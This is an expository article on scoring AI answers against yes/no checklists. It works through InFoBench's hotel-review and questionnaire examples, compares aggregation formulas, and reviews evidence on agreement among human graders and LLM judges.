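# Scoring AI answers against checklists of yes/no requirements

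## How a request becomes a list of questions and a score

Checklist scoring is a way of grading the answers that language models give to open-ended requests. Someone breaks the request into yes/no questions, a person or another language model answers each question about the text, and a formula turns the yeses and noes into a score. The list is called a checklist, or a "rubric" in most papers, and each question is an item. A language model that grades is called a judge, and people who grade are called graders. The usual alternative is an overall grade, which is either one mark for the whole answer or a preference for one of two answers.

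In *INFOBENCH*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) objected that an overall grade doesn't show why an answer earned it, and that graders struggle to agree about answers that do only part of what the user wanted. Checklist scoring has since spread well beyond instruction following. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) describe its use in model evaluation, training and safety work. One of their examples is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria.

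### Writing the items

Qin and colleagues' benchmark, InFoBench, has 500 requests and 2,250 checklist items. One of the simpler requests is "Make a questionnaire to help hotel guests write hotel reviews." Its three checklist items are whether the text is a questionnaire, whether its design suits hotel guests, and whether it would help them write reviews.

A harder request is for ten one-sentence hotel reviews by ten customers, half positive and half negative, each opening with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. That one has eight items, here slightly shortened:

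1. Does the text include hotel reviews?
2. Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers?
3. Is each review just one sentence long?
4. Are five positive and five negative?
5. Does each begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number?
6. Does a summary follow the reviews?
7. Does the summary have two sentences?
8. Does it capture the overall sentiment and key points?

A subject expert wrote the items, and a second expert checked them until both found the request natural and the items clear and atomic. An atomic item tests exactly one requirement, and a grader can answer it without the others. Chen, Han and colleagues' survey describes it as a question of "whether" and never of "how much". *DIALEVAL* (2026), which describes a system for splitting requests automatically, adds that meeting one item should not automatically satisfy another.

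By that standard, even the hotel list has small flaws. Any answer with exactly ten hotel reviews passes item 1 as well as meeting the review count in item 2, and item 2 itself combines the number of reviews with the number of customers. The summary items overlap more seriously. A model that stops after the tenth review has left out one thing, but it fails three items and scores 5 out of 8, because a missing summary cannot have two sentences or capture anything. Whether that is too harsh depends on how much the user cared about the summary, which the list doesn't record.

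The questionnaire has a different problem. "Helpful" is a single requirement, but Qin and colleagues concede that people will not easily agree on what it means.

All eleven of these items are requirements stated in the requests. A good answer usually has to satisfy unstated requirements too. For example, the ten reviews should presumably differ from one another and sound like something a hotel guest would write. Qin and colleagues kept to stated intentions and left truthfulness and harmlessness aside. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) included unstated requirements in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They had models write 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question, and they wanted the items to cover factual accuracy, logic, completeness, style and safety, with further items for common mistakes. This catches failures that a list of stated requirements would miss, but it lets whoever writes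 the list decide what a good answer needs on points where the user expressed no view.

### Answering them

Even with yes/no questions, someone has to decide how fully an answer must meet a requirement to get a yes. InFoBench is strict, so if even one of the hotel reviews runs to two sentences, item 3 gets a no. An item also gets a no when it asks about something the text doesn't contain, such as whether the second sentence is a compound sentence when there is only one sentence.

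*EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark of answers drawn from company documents, uses less strict judge instructions. The judge can answer yes if an answer meets the core of an item "with only minor flaws", so nine short reviews and one long one might well pass. A conditional requirement, such as what to do if the documents contradict each other, counts as met when the condition never arises. Two benchmarks could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same item and text.

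Checklist methods can also differ in what the judge sees. When GPT-4 graded for InFoBench, it received the answer, any source text the task came with, and the items one after another, with its own earlier verdicts in view. It did not receive the request. Qin and colleagues assumed that the items already contained everything the request required. If an item lost some of the request's meaning, the judge could not recover it. The instructions in *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of judges, are just as strict about partial success but direct the judge to read each item in the context of the whole request.

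Some items don't need a judge. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, restricted their benchmark, IFEval, to 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as a word count or a ban on commas. A plain text comparison can still wrongly fail an answer, for example when the user wants an email to end with a particular sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser count that ignores such formatting, as well as a stray opening or closing line. GPT-4 followed 83.57% of instructions by the strict count and 85.37% by the looser one.

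### Combining the answers

Suppose there are $N$ requests, and the checklist for request $i$ has $m_i$ items. Let $r_{ij}$ be 1 if the answer to request $i$ meets item $j$, and 0 if it does not. InFoBench's score, the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio or DRFR, pools the items of all requests and takes the share met:

$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CFBench*, a Chinese-language benchmark, instead work out the share for each request and then average the shares:

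$$\text{Mean of shares} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_j r_{ij}\right)$$

They also report an all-must-pass score, under which an answer earns credit only if it meets every item:

$$\text{All-must-pass} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \prod_j r_{ij}$$

A model might write a good questionnaire, meeting 3 of 3 items, and then meet 6 of 8 on the hotel reviews because one review is too long and the summary runs to three sentences. The same answers and verdicts give three different scores. The DRFR is 9/11, or 0.818. The mean of the two shares is (1 + 0.75)/2, or 0.875. The all-must-pass score is (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5.

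The gap between 0.818 and 0.875 comes entirely from the different lengths of the lists. DRFR weights every item equally, so the hotel reviews request accounts for eight elevenths of the score, whereas the mean of shares gives each request half the weight. The choice between these methods can change how real models rank. The harder half of InFoBench has 248 of the 500 requests but 1,560 of the 2,250 items. On the published scores, Claude 2.1 beats Llama-2-70b-chat by 86.4 to 84.4. Weighting the two halves by their number of requests instead would put Llama ahead by about 85.9 to 85.4.

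All-must-pass is a much harsher rule, and it gets harsher as lists grow. A model that meets each item nine times in ten, with failures independent of one another, completes an eight-item list only 43% of the time. In IFEval, where most prompts carry no more than three instructions, the two ways of counting stay fairly close: by Zhou and colleagues' strict count GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the instructions and fully satisfied 76.89% of the prompts. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models requests with up to twelve constraints, again with a program doing the checking. At eight constraints the models met about 41% of the items, but all eight together only 5.7% of the time. (These are averages over models of very unequal strength. A single model that met each item independently 41% of the time would complete fewer than one list in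 a thousand.)

The choice of rule also affects how models rank. In Vasileva's results, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks third of the fifteen models by requests fully met and eleventh by items met. Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of items, compared with Gemini's 42.1%, but fully met only 12.4% of requests, compared with Gemini's 39.4%. Vasileva attributes such gaps to how much a model's failures cluster in the same answers. Which model is better depends on how the user will use the answer. Someone who feeds the text straight into another program needs every constraint to hold, while someone who will edit it by hand may prefer the model with fewer faults overall.

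None of these rules makes one item more important than another within a list. A weighted sum does. Each item gets a weight $w_{ij}$, and the score for request $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, r_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research reports on everyday questions, uses weights from human annotators and averages $s_i$ over tasks. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by category, with 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In the hotel case, if the two failed items on sentence length have weight 1 and the other six have weight 3, the reviews score 18/20, or 0.9. If the weights are swapped, they score 6/12, or 0.5.

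*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), by Yang, Pan and colleagues, gives an example in which equal weights let a response with the wrong capital of France outscore one that correctly names Paris, because the wrong one has a heading and a friendly closing. They instead have a model compare the items two at a time for importance and derive weights from the comparisons. Across six sets of paired answers, this method picked the preferred answer more often than equal weights did, by between 1.3 and 4.2 percentage points. They chose two of the method's settings separately for each set, which may somewhat inflate the gains.

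Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) sound more sceptical of weighting in *From Structure to Validity*. Holding items and verdicts fixed, they found that other ways of combining them changed accuracy by at most 1.67 points, usually downward. But their baseline already weighted each item from 1 to 5 for importance, so the result counts only against more elaborate weighting. Together, I think the two results support at most the claim that sensible weights add a few points on average, and far more in occasional cases like the capital of France.

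In a weighted sum, minor successes can still offset a major failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a compromise that sets the score to zero if the answer fails any essential item and otherwise uses the weighted sum. Weighting alone also doesn't handle items that depend on each other, such as the hotel summary and its length. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out this weakness of flat lists.

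No single scoring rule has become standard. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports several medical benchmarks side by side, including HealthBench Professional, which gives partial credit, and PhysicianBench, which requires a model to pass every checkpoint in a case. Both use a scale from 0 to 100, but a score of 50 means something quite different on each.

### When the score represents the request

Suppose that every verdict is correct. The score can still misrepresent the request, and there are three ways for that to happen.

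The list may leave out something the request requires. For example, an answer with five copies of "The room was clean" and five of "The room was dirty", correctly numbered and followed by an accurate two-sentence summary, would arguably meet all eight items but be useless. The list may also contain something the request does not require. An item requiring each review to mention the breakfast would lower the scores of good answers, and under all-must-pass it would fail them. A good answer that the checklist marks as failing is a false fail. Both kinds of checklist fault are much older than language models. The measurement textbook chapter *Unified validity and threats* uses the term *construct underrepresentation* when a test omits part of what it should measure, and *construct misrepresentation* when something else affects the result.

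The remaining condition is that the scoring rule must combine the items as the person making the request would. If that person's software splits the text wherever "CUSTOMER" appears, an answer without the prefix is useless to them, however good the reviews are. If they only want ideas for a website, the prefix hardly matters. The request is worded the same in both cases, so nobody can tell the right rule from the request alone.

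### Agreement and validity

Testing those conditions directly requires independent evidence of what the requester wanted. Measuring whether graders agree is much easier, and papers report this agreement in several ways.

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, then $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$. Two graders who each say yes to 90% of items would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. Qin and colleagues use Fleiss' version, which handles more than two graders, and read 0.21 to 0.40 as fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

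Kendall's tau compares two rankings. In its simplest form, it is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated when some grades are missing, and on a five-point scale it can count a 4 versus a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 versus a 5.

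None of these statistics measures validity, which is whether the score reflects what it should. Three careful graders could agree on every item for the ten copied reviews and still pass a useless answer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with seven judges. A good judge should change its verdict when an edit alters the relevant quality, and keep it otherwise. But a judge can be consistent partly because it misses changes. Among judges that were highly stable under harmless edits, the score for stability was 0.945, but the score for responding to edits that mattered was only 0.319.

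The same caution applies to human graders. They will agree almost perfectly on whether a text contains the word "hotel", but their agreement doesn't show that the text is a good set of reviews. When splitting a request raises agreement, as it did for Qin and colleagues' graders, part of the gain may come from replacing a hard question with several easier ones.

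## InFoBench: checklist scores and overall grades from the same graders

It is hard to tell from separate studies whether graders agree more when they use a checklist. *Consultation Checklists* (2022), which tested checklists for grading medical notes written by software, found much higher agreement than an earlier study based on error counts. But the two studies differed in their data, sample sizes and number of graders, so the checklist may not explain the difference. For InFoBench, Qin and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same three people grade the same answers both with a checklist and with an overall grade.

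### Building the benchmark

InFoBench has 252 easy requests and 248 hard ones. The easy requests come from a widely used collection and average 18 words and 2.74 checklist items. Qin and colleagues considered them too simple to distinguish between recent models, and often ambiguous or subjective, so they wrote the hard requests themselves, across 72 subject areas from law to painting. The hard requests average 59 words and 6.29 items. As with the hotel examples, one expert wrote the items and another checked them.

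Each checklist item has up to three labels from five types of constraint. Content constraints concern what the answer covers, and linguistic constraints concern its grammar or vocabulary, such as the use of Victorian English. Style constraints concern tone and audience, format constraints require a form such as a sonnet or a bulleted list, and number constraints set quantities such as a 500-word limit. Content accounts for 65% of the labels in the easy set and 40% in the hard set. Number constraints, which usually have a definite answer, rise from 1% of labels in the easy set (8 of 792) to 19% in the hard set (411 of 2,174). So the hard requests are longer, but many of their requirements are more clear-cut.

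Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for InFoBench Dataset* prints one of the hard requests in full. It asks for a two-page non-disclosure agreement between two parties to a software project, and its checklist has eleven items, including the 250-word limit per page, the five-year term and the line of dashes between the pages. Most are easy to check, but a single item covers the definitions of "confidential information", "disclosure" and "recipient". Under the strict marking rule, an answer that defines two of the three terms fails that item just as an answer that defines none does. So even with two experts, not every item was atomic. None of the eleven items covers whether the agreement would protect the person who needs it, which is presumably what that person cares about most.

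### Grading the same answers twice

For their first experiment, Qin and colleagues took 25 requests from each set and collected answers from five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude-v1, and the smaller Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-13B. Three specialists in natural language processing independently graded all 250 answers. They first gave each answer an overall grade from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the answer was irrelevant, a 3 that it lacked critical details or contained inaccuracies, and a 5 that it was accurate, detailed and exactly what the request required. They then assessed each answer again with the checklists.

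A grade from 1 to 5 and a share of items met are on different scales, so Qin and colleagues turned both into pairwise verdicts. For each pair of answers to the same request, the verdict was the answer the grader scored higher, or a tie if the scores were equal. For example, if a grader gave two sets of hotel reviews a 4 and a 3 but found that each met six of the eight items, the grades favored the first set and the checklist verdict was a tie. Each request had five answers, which make ten pairs, so there were 500 pairs over the 50 requests. They then used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the three graders agreed on these verdicts.

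| Kappa for pairwise verdicts | Easy (25 requests) | Hard (25 requests) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 0.241 | 0.302 | 0.284 |
| Checklist | 0.537 | 0.493 | 0.532 |

By the paper's interpretation of kappa, agreement rose from fair to moderate. If the three verdicts were equally common, a kappa of 0.284 would mean that two graders agreed on about 52% of pairs, and 0.532 would mean about 69%, so experts with a checklist would still disagree on nearly a third.

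Other checklist studies report higher agreement, but on single items. In *TRACE Bench* (2026), a benchmark of role-play conversations, seven people judged 600 items with a kappa of 0.7255. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 items, for a kappa of 0.82. A pairwise verdict in InFoBench depends on every item for both answers, so one different yes or no can turn a tie into a win. The InFoBench experts may have agreed on single items about as well as the graders in the later studies.

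The table in the InFoBench paper shows a larger gain in agreement on the easy requests (0.296) than on the hard ones (0.191), although the paper's introduction presents the gain as especially large on the hard set. Part of the reason is that the overall grades were already more consistent on the hard set. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) gives a correlation for the experts' grades of 0.353 on the easy requests and 0.519 on the hard ones. Perhaps it is easier to agree that an answer is poor when it has an obvious fault, such as containing seven reviews instead of ten.

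Longer lists also give graders more chances to differ. If two graders independently had a 90% chance of agreeing on each item, they would agree on every item for a pair of answers 53% of the time with three-item lists and 28% of the time with six-item lists. Many of those differences would not change which answer wins, but some would. Whatever the cause, the pattern doesn't fit well with the usual argument for checklists, which is that complicated requests are too much to grade at once. If that were the main reason splitting a request helps, the gain should have been larger for complicated requests.

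### Other explanations for the gain

Qin and colleagues always had the experts give their overall grades first, so that the checklists could not influence those grades. This was a sensible precaution, but the graders had already read every answer when they reached the checklists. People notice things on a second reading that they missed on the first, which might raise agreement with any method.

The order could also have lowered the experts' agreement on the checklists, since their overall impressions often differed. A grader who had just given an answer a 2 may have been quicker to fail it on a borderline item. This is the halo effect, in which a general impression influences judgments of particular qualities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a comparison of automatic judges, has the judge take one item at a time in its main runs, partly because of this effect. The published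 results don't show which influence was stronger. A control group that gave overall grades twice would have shown how much of the gain came from rereading.

I think a bigger problem is that the two methods measured different things. The 1-to-5 scale covered accuracy and detail, while the checklists covered only what each request stated. Suppose a user asks for a 100-word history of a famous hotel, and the model gets the opening date wrong. A grader who knows the date might give the answer a 3, and one who doesn't might give it a 5. Both would give it full marks on a checklist covering length, topic and form. They would agree more because the checklist leaves out accuracy, not because it splits up the request. To isolate the effect of splitting, one could show graders the full list of requirements and ask for a single grade based only on how well the answer meets them.

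Ties are a related problem. A three-item checklist allows only four scores, so at least two of the five answers to such a request must tie. If all three graders agree that a detailed questionnaire and a bland one both meet every item, the checklist result is a unanimous tie. With overall grades, one grader might prefer the detailed questionnaire, another might prefer the bland one because it is quicker to fill in, and the third might give both a 4. The graders hold the same differing opinions under both methods, but only the overall grades show them.

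Kappa doesn't remove this problem. It accounts for how common ties are, so a large number of ties won't automatically raise it, but it doesn't distinguish ties between equally good answers from ties that occur only because the list is too short. Qin and colleagues published the kappas without the share of ties, so it is unclear how much this affected the result.

The sample is also small, which Qin and colleagues list first among their limitations. Three people graded answers to fifty requests, a tenth of the benchmark. The 500 pairs are weaker evidence than 500 independent pairs would be, because each answer appears in four of them and one unusual grade can affect all four. Still, the gain was around 0.2 or more in both sets, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in a few requests. It is much less certain that three other experts would show a gain of the same size.

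So the experiment gives decent evidence that these three experts ranked answers more consistently after someone else had decided which requirements counted, but little evidence about whether the rankings were better. Qin and colleagues could have tested that by asking the people who wanted the texts to choose the answer they would use, and then comparing how well each method predicted their choices.

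### The trouble with "helpful"

Nobody is likely to dispute the first two items for the hotel questionnaire. The third uses the word "helpful", which Qin and colleagues concede is hard to define, so graders have roughly the same difficulty with it as with an overall grade.

The checklist is still useful in one sense, because it confines the disagreement to one item. But helping guests write reviews is the whole purpose of the request. Almost any competent model will produce a questionnaire for hotel guests, which earns two thirds of the score. Competent answers then differ in score only on the third item, so for them the checklist amounts to an overall grade with two possible values.

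Dropping the item would make the graders agree almost perfectly, but nearly all competent answers would tie. Replacing it with concrete items, such as whether the questionnaire covers the room, the staff and the food, would also raise agreement. However, the checklist's author would then be deciding what helps a guest, and a short questionnaire that prompts people to describe their best and worst moments might fail. Keeping the item preserves the purpose of the request, but the verdicts then depend on who is grading.

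Items like this are common. Qin and colleagues also mention items about whether a title is "appealing" and whether a letter has "around" 250 words. On roughly 30% to 40% of the items, one of the three experts disagreed with the other two about at least two of the five models' answers. Some of this disagreement must come from carelessness or error, but it is a lot for questions that were written to be clear. Furuhashi and colleagues classified 43 of the 50 requests as open-ended, meaning that good answers can differ widely, and they expect less agreement on such requests even with a checklist.

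### Experts, crowd workers and GPT-4

In the second experiment, Qin and colleagues used the same checklists to compare the three experts with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and with a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Three workers graded the five answers to each request, and each received a dollar per request. The majority verdict counted for both the experts and the workers.

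| Over 50 requests and five models | Experts | Crowd workers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1,416 | $187.50 | $19.40 |
| Time in minutes | 1,440 | 2,160 | 60 |
| Items matching the expert majority | 100% by definition | 84% | 89% |
| Pairwise verdicts matching the experts | 100% by definition | 51.6% | 59.0% |
| Pairs with the winner and loser swapped | 0% by definition | 13.7% | 3.0% |

GPT-4 matched the experts on 93% of items in the easy set and 87% in the hard set, compared with 90% and 81% for the crowd workers, and it cost about a tenth as much. The cost comparison covers only the grading. Experts still had to write and check every item, and Qin and colleagues give this manual work as the reason the benchmark would be hard to enlarge.

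Accuracy in the paper means the rate of agreement with the expert majority on the same checklists, so the experts score 100% and the scores don't reveal any faults in the checklists. A single expert would be a fairer comparison for GPT-4, and the disagreement figures allow a rough estimate. If one expert dissented on at least two of five answers for 30% to 40% of items, then at least 12% to 16% of all verdicts were split. On average, each expert was the odd one out in a third of those. The average expert therefore matched the majority at most 95% or 96% of the time, and perhaps much less, even though each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. GPT-4's 89% was probably closer to a single expert's score than the table suggests.

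The pairwise results are much worse, because errors on single items add up. A request has 4.5 items on average, so comparing two answers takes about nine verdicts. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on only 59% of pairs. In nearly all the other pairs, one of them had a tie and the other had a winner. These disagreements matter less for a benchmark score, which averages over hundreds of requests, provided that the judge's errors don't favour particular models. A judge that differs from the experts four times in ten is of limited use for choosing the better of two answers to one request.

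GPT-4's errors also leaned towards leniency. Qin and colleagues print six examples in which the experts had largely agreed and GPT-4 was wrong, and in all six GPT-4 had passed an answer that should have failed. One model, told to write an eviction notice for a tenant called John Smith, repeated the request in the past tense. GPT-4 found that the notice included the tenant's name. It judged without seeing the request, which may have made the repetition harder to recognise. Another model wrote a 17-character string and said it had 20 characters, and GPT-4 accepted that too.

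Their case study of a difficult request shows the same tendency. The user wanted a DNA sequence with fixed proportions of its four building blocks, and the checklist had six items. Across six models' answers, GPT-4 and the experts disagreed on 13 of the 36 checks, and GPT-4 was more lenient in ten of them. The judge in *BLUEX v2* also erred mostly towards leniency, so the problem persisted after the 2023 version of GPT-4.

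The checklist may have contributed to at least one of the six errors. A user asked for a seven-day painting challenge with a task and a difficulty level for each day. The model gave the tasks but no difficulty levels, and GPT-4 answered yes to a single checklist item that covered both. Separate items for the tasks and the difficulty levels would have made the omission harder to miss.

Qin and colleagues let GPT-4 see its earlier verdicts because they found that this worked better than giving it all the items at once or each one separately. This finding conflicts with the worry about halo effects, which is a reason to judge each item separately. The paper gives no figures for the three versions, so it is hard to say how much weight the finding deserves.

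### The scores as history

InFoBench tested six models on the full benchmark, with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as judge. The best, gpt-4-1106-preview, met 89.4% of the items, and the weakest, Vicuna-13b-v1.5, met 78.4%. All six did best on content and style constraints and worst on number and linguistic constraints. These models are long out of date, but the scoring method is still in use. In *Prosa*, Malaquias (2026) applies the same formula, on a scale from 0 to 100, to conversations with Brazilian users.

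Qin and colleagues also repeated the grading with gpt-4-1106-preview as judge. The ranking of the six models stayed the same, but every score fell by between 3.9 and 6.0 points. Four of the five gaps between neighbouring models in the original ranking were 2.7 points or less, so a model graded by the newer judge could place several positions lower on a list compiled with the older one, even if its answers were the same.

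## InFoBench's answers graded again by newer judges

In Qin and colleagues' first experiment, the same three experts gave 250 answers both overall grades and checklist verdicts. A researcher can therefore have a model grade the same answers both ways and see which result comes closer to the experts'. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) did this with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. Neither model matched the experts better with checklists than with overall grades, even though the experts had agreed with one another more when they used checklists.

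### Overall grades and checklist verdicts from two judges

Each judge gave every answer an overall grade from 1 to 5 and also answered the yes/no items. Huynh and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned it, rather than using the score the model wrote. A judge that assigns 70% probability to a 4 and 30% to a 5 gives a grade of 4.3, and one that assigns 90% to "yes" gives the item 0.9. For the checklists, they tried one call to the judge per item (separate grading) and one call for the whole list (batched grading). They measured agreement with the experts using a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties.

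| Kendall's tau with the experts | GPT-4o, same method as experts | Llama, same method as experts | GPT-4o, against experts' overall grades | Llama, against experts' overall grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 0.536 | 0.470 | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Checklist, one call per item | 0.464 | 0.445 | 0.474 | 0.421 |
| Checklist, one call for all items | 0.167 | 0.166 | 0.340 | 0.183 |

The difference between separate and batched grading was statistically significant for both judges. The paper doesn't report a significance test for the difference between overall grades and checklists, which was only 0.025 when Llama graded checklist items separately.

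Huynh and colleagues suggest that checklists did worse because a plain ratio of yeses to noes ignores how much each requirement matters. An expert might give a 4 to ten good hotel reviews that lack the "CUSTOMER" prefix and a 1 to ten correctly labelled reviews of a restaurant, even though the restaurant reviews fail only one or two more checklist items. The experts' own scores lend this some support. The same people graded the same answers both overall and by checklist, and the two rankings correlated with a tau of only about 0.53 to 0.55 (the paper prints two slightly different values).

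However, unequal weights can't explain the fall from 0.464 to 0.167, because separate and batched grading use the same items and arithmetic. Huynh and colleagues propose this explanation when comparing overall grades with batched grading. For GPT-4o that gap is 0.369, and grading each item in its own call removes 0.297 of it.

The remaining 0.072 is hard to interpret, partly because the judge's overall grades are compared with the experts' overall grades, while its checklist verdicts are compared with the experts' checklist verdicts. One set of expert scores may be easier to match than the other.

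Ties make the problem worse. For the overall grades, Huynh and colleagues averaged the three experts' scores, which allows 13 different values. For the checklists they took the majority verdict, which allows only two values per item. According to the notes on their tables, the same-method comparison uses individual scores, not totals. If the experts said yes to 80% of items, their verdicts would tie in 68% of all pairs, while the judge's probabilities, such as 0.97 and 0.94, would hardly ever tie. Even a judge that ranked every item the experts passed above every item they failed would reach a tau of only $\sqrt{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}$, or about 0.57. On that scale, 0.464 would be a rather good result. It would also have nothing to do with weights, because it is calculated before the items are added up.

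The right-hand half of the table is a fairer comparison because it compares every method with the experts' overall grades. The models' overall grades still match these more closely than separate checklist grading does, by 0.062 for GPT-4o and 0.049 for Llama. That isn't surprising, because the experts considered accuracy in their overall grades, while the checklists left it out. GPT-4o's overall grades matched the experts' checklist scores with a tau of 0.541, about as well as they matched the experts' overall grades. The paper has no directly comparable figure for GPT-4o's checklist totals, so we can't tell from it which method better predicts how many requirements the experts thought an answer met.

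The judges also did much better when the experts agreed with each other. On the roughly one quarter of answers where all three experts gave the same overall grade, GPT-4o's overall grades reached a tau of 0.792. The figure was 0.559 where two experts agreed and 0.220 where all three differed. Llama's fell from 0.730 to 0.083. Part of the drop is probably because experts agree on answers that are obviously excellent or hopeless, which any competent judge can rank. The rest suggests a limit that rewording the checklist won't remove, since a judge can't reliably match one person's score when another person would have given a different one.

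Huynh and colleagues also showed the judges three graded examples: an answer that met every requirement, one that met half and one that met none. Tau for overall grades rose to 0.585 for GPT-4o and 0.578 for Llama, though neither gain was significant. Adding examples and some extra context made almost no difference to checklist grading. Each request has its own list, so seeing how someone graded a table of geological landmarks doesn't help much with the items for a hotel questionnaire.

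### One call per item or one call for the whole list

When the judges graded a whole checklist at once, their probabilities were heavily skewed towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues report that the spread of verdicts looked more like the experts' when the judges graded each item in a separate call.

Tau depends only on the order of the scores, so it wouldn't change if a judge raised every answer's score by the same amount. A lean towards "yes" can lower tau when the judge passes bad answers along with good ones. An answer with six hotel reviews and an answer with ten may then both score close to 8 out of 8, and tiny differences in probability determine which ranks higher.

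Huynh and colleagues blame confirmation bias, in which a judge forms an opinion early and its later verdicts follow that opinion. Language models are open to this because each verdict they write depends on the text before it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, demonstrated the effect in a related setting, where small open models graded 25 separate texts in one call. Replacing a model's earlier verdicts with verdicts from another batch changed between 7% and 23% of its decisions, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed between 9% and 26%. Each verdict was on a different text, whereas checklist grading involves several verdicts on one text, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

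Other results fit confirmation bias less well. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared separate and batched grading of medical and scientific answers, using the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct verdict. Batching lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller of the two judges, a model with 3 billion parameters, give more yes verdicts at every position in the list. If early yeses caused later ones, this increase should grow towards the end of the list, but it was largest in the early and middle positions and smallest near the end. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

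Huynh and colleagues also had the same two judges rate school essays on qualities such as organization and word choice. Batching never changed tau by more than 0.06 on these ratings, and sometimes raised it. The sharp drop on InFoBench may therefore be partly due to the yes/no format or the particular prompt, and a tau as low as 0.167 shouldn't be taken as typical of batching.

In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) also studied instruction following. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on items that deserve a yes and items that deserve a no, so guessing scores 50%. When the judges explained each verdict before giving it, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% grading items separately and 70.4% grading whole lists, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% and 69.9% respectively.

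Pan and colleagues' choice of items probably exaggerates the gap between batch and separate grading. To find difficult cases, they first had four models grade whole lists in one call and discarded every item on which the four agreed. That removed most of the items that a judge can easily grade in a batch. They then settled the correct verdicts mainly by having models look at the remaining items one at a time, which is closer to separate grading. On an ordinary list, the gap is likely to be smaller than 7 to 12 points.

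The length of the graded text also matters. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested judges against human verdicts on research reports and on records of coding agents at work. The reports averaged about 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the coding records about 49,400. Batching had small and mixed effects on the reports. On the coding records, all six judges did worse once a call contained four or five items, often by more than ten points. A judge has to find evidence in the record for each item, so a batch requires several searches in one call.

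Separate calls are therefore safer, especially with a small judge or a long text. The system running the judge can reduce their cost by storing and reusing the shared part of the prompt, as Xie and Alanwar recommend. Newer judges may be better than older ones at grading a whole list at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared three inexpensive models from 2026 with other automatic judges and reached the same main conclusions whether the models graded items separately or together. This is only indirect evidence that grading items together did little harm.

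Huynh and colleagues didn't test the setup Qin and colleagues preferred, in which the judge checks one item at a time and can see its earlier verdicts, so their results aren't evidence against that setup.

### Checklists only where the judge wavers

InFoBench's experts wrote the checklists in these comparisons. Most people who want to grade an answer have no expert to write a checklist, so they ask a model for one. Furuhashi and colleagues tested whether model-written checklists help a judge, and whether one is needed for every answer.

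GPT-4o wrote all the checklists, using six methods. The first was a plain prompt, and the second also told the model to consider what a correct answer might contain. The third and fourth asked for 0.5 and 1.5 times as many items as the plain prompt had produced. In the fifth, the model criticised and rewrote its own list, and the sixth used a prompt from an earlier study. On InFoBench, the shortest lists averaged 2.5 items and the longest 7.3.

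Eight judges then used the lists: GPT-4o itself and seven open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. A judge with a checklist first answered each item with yes, no or not applicable, then gave an overall verdict. The checklist answers prepared the judge for that verdict but were not used as the score. Without a checklist, the judge wrote out its reasons before giving its verdict.

The newer judges graded the 250 InFoBench answers from 1 to 5, with the experts' rounded average grade as the target. They also chose the better answer in each of 885 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction following that includes pairs intended to mislead a judge.

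To decide when a judge needed a checklist, Furuhashi and colleagues had each judge grade everything ten times without one. For pairs of answers, they counted the votes for the less popular answer, so if a judge preferred one set of hotel reviews seven times and the other three times, the count was 3. The judge received a checklist only if the count reached a chosen threshold between 1 and 5. For single answers, they applied a threshold to the standard deviation of the ten grades instead. They compared this selective use with always giving the judge a checklist and with never giving it one.

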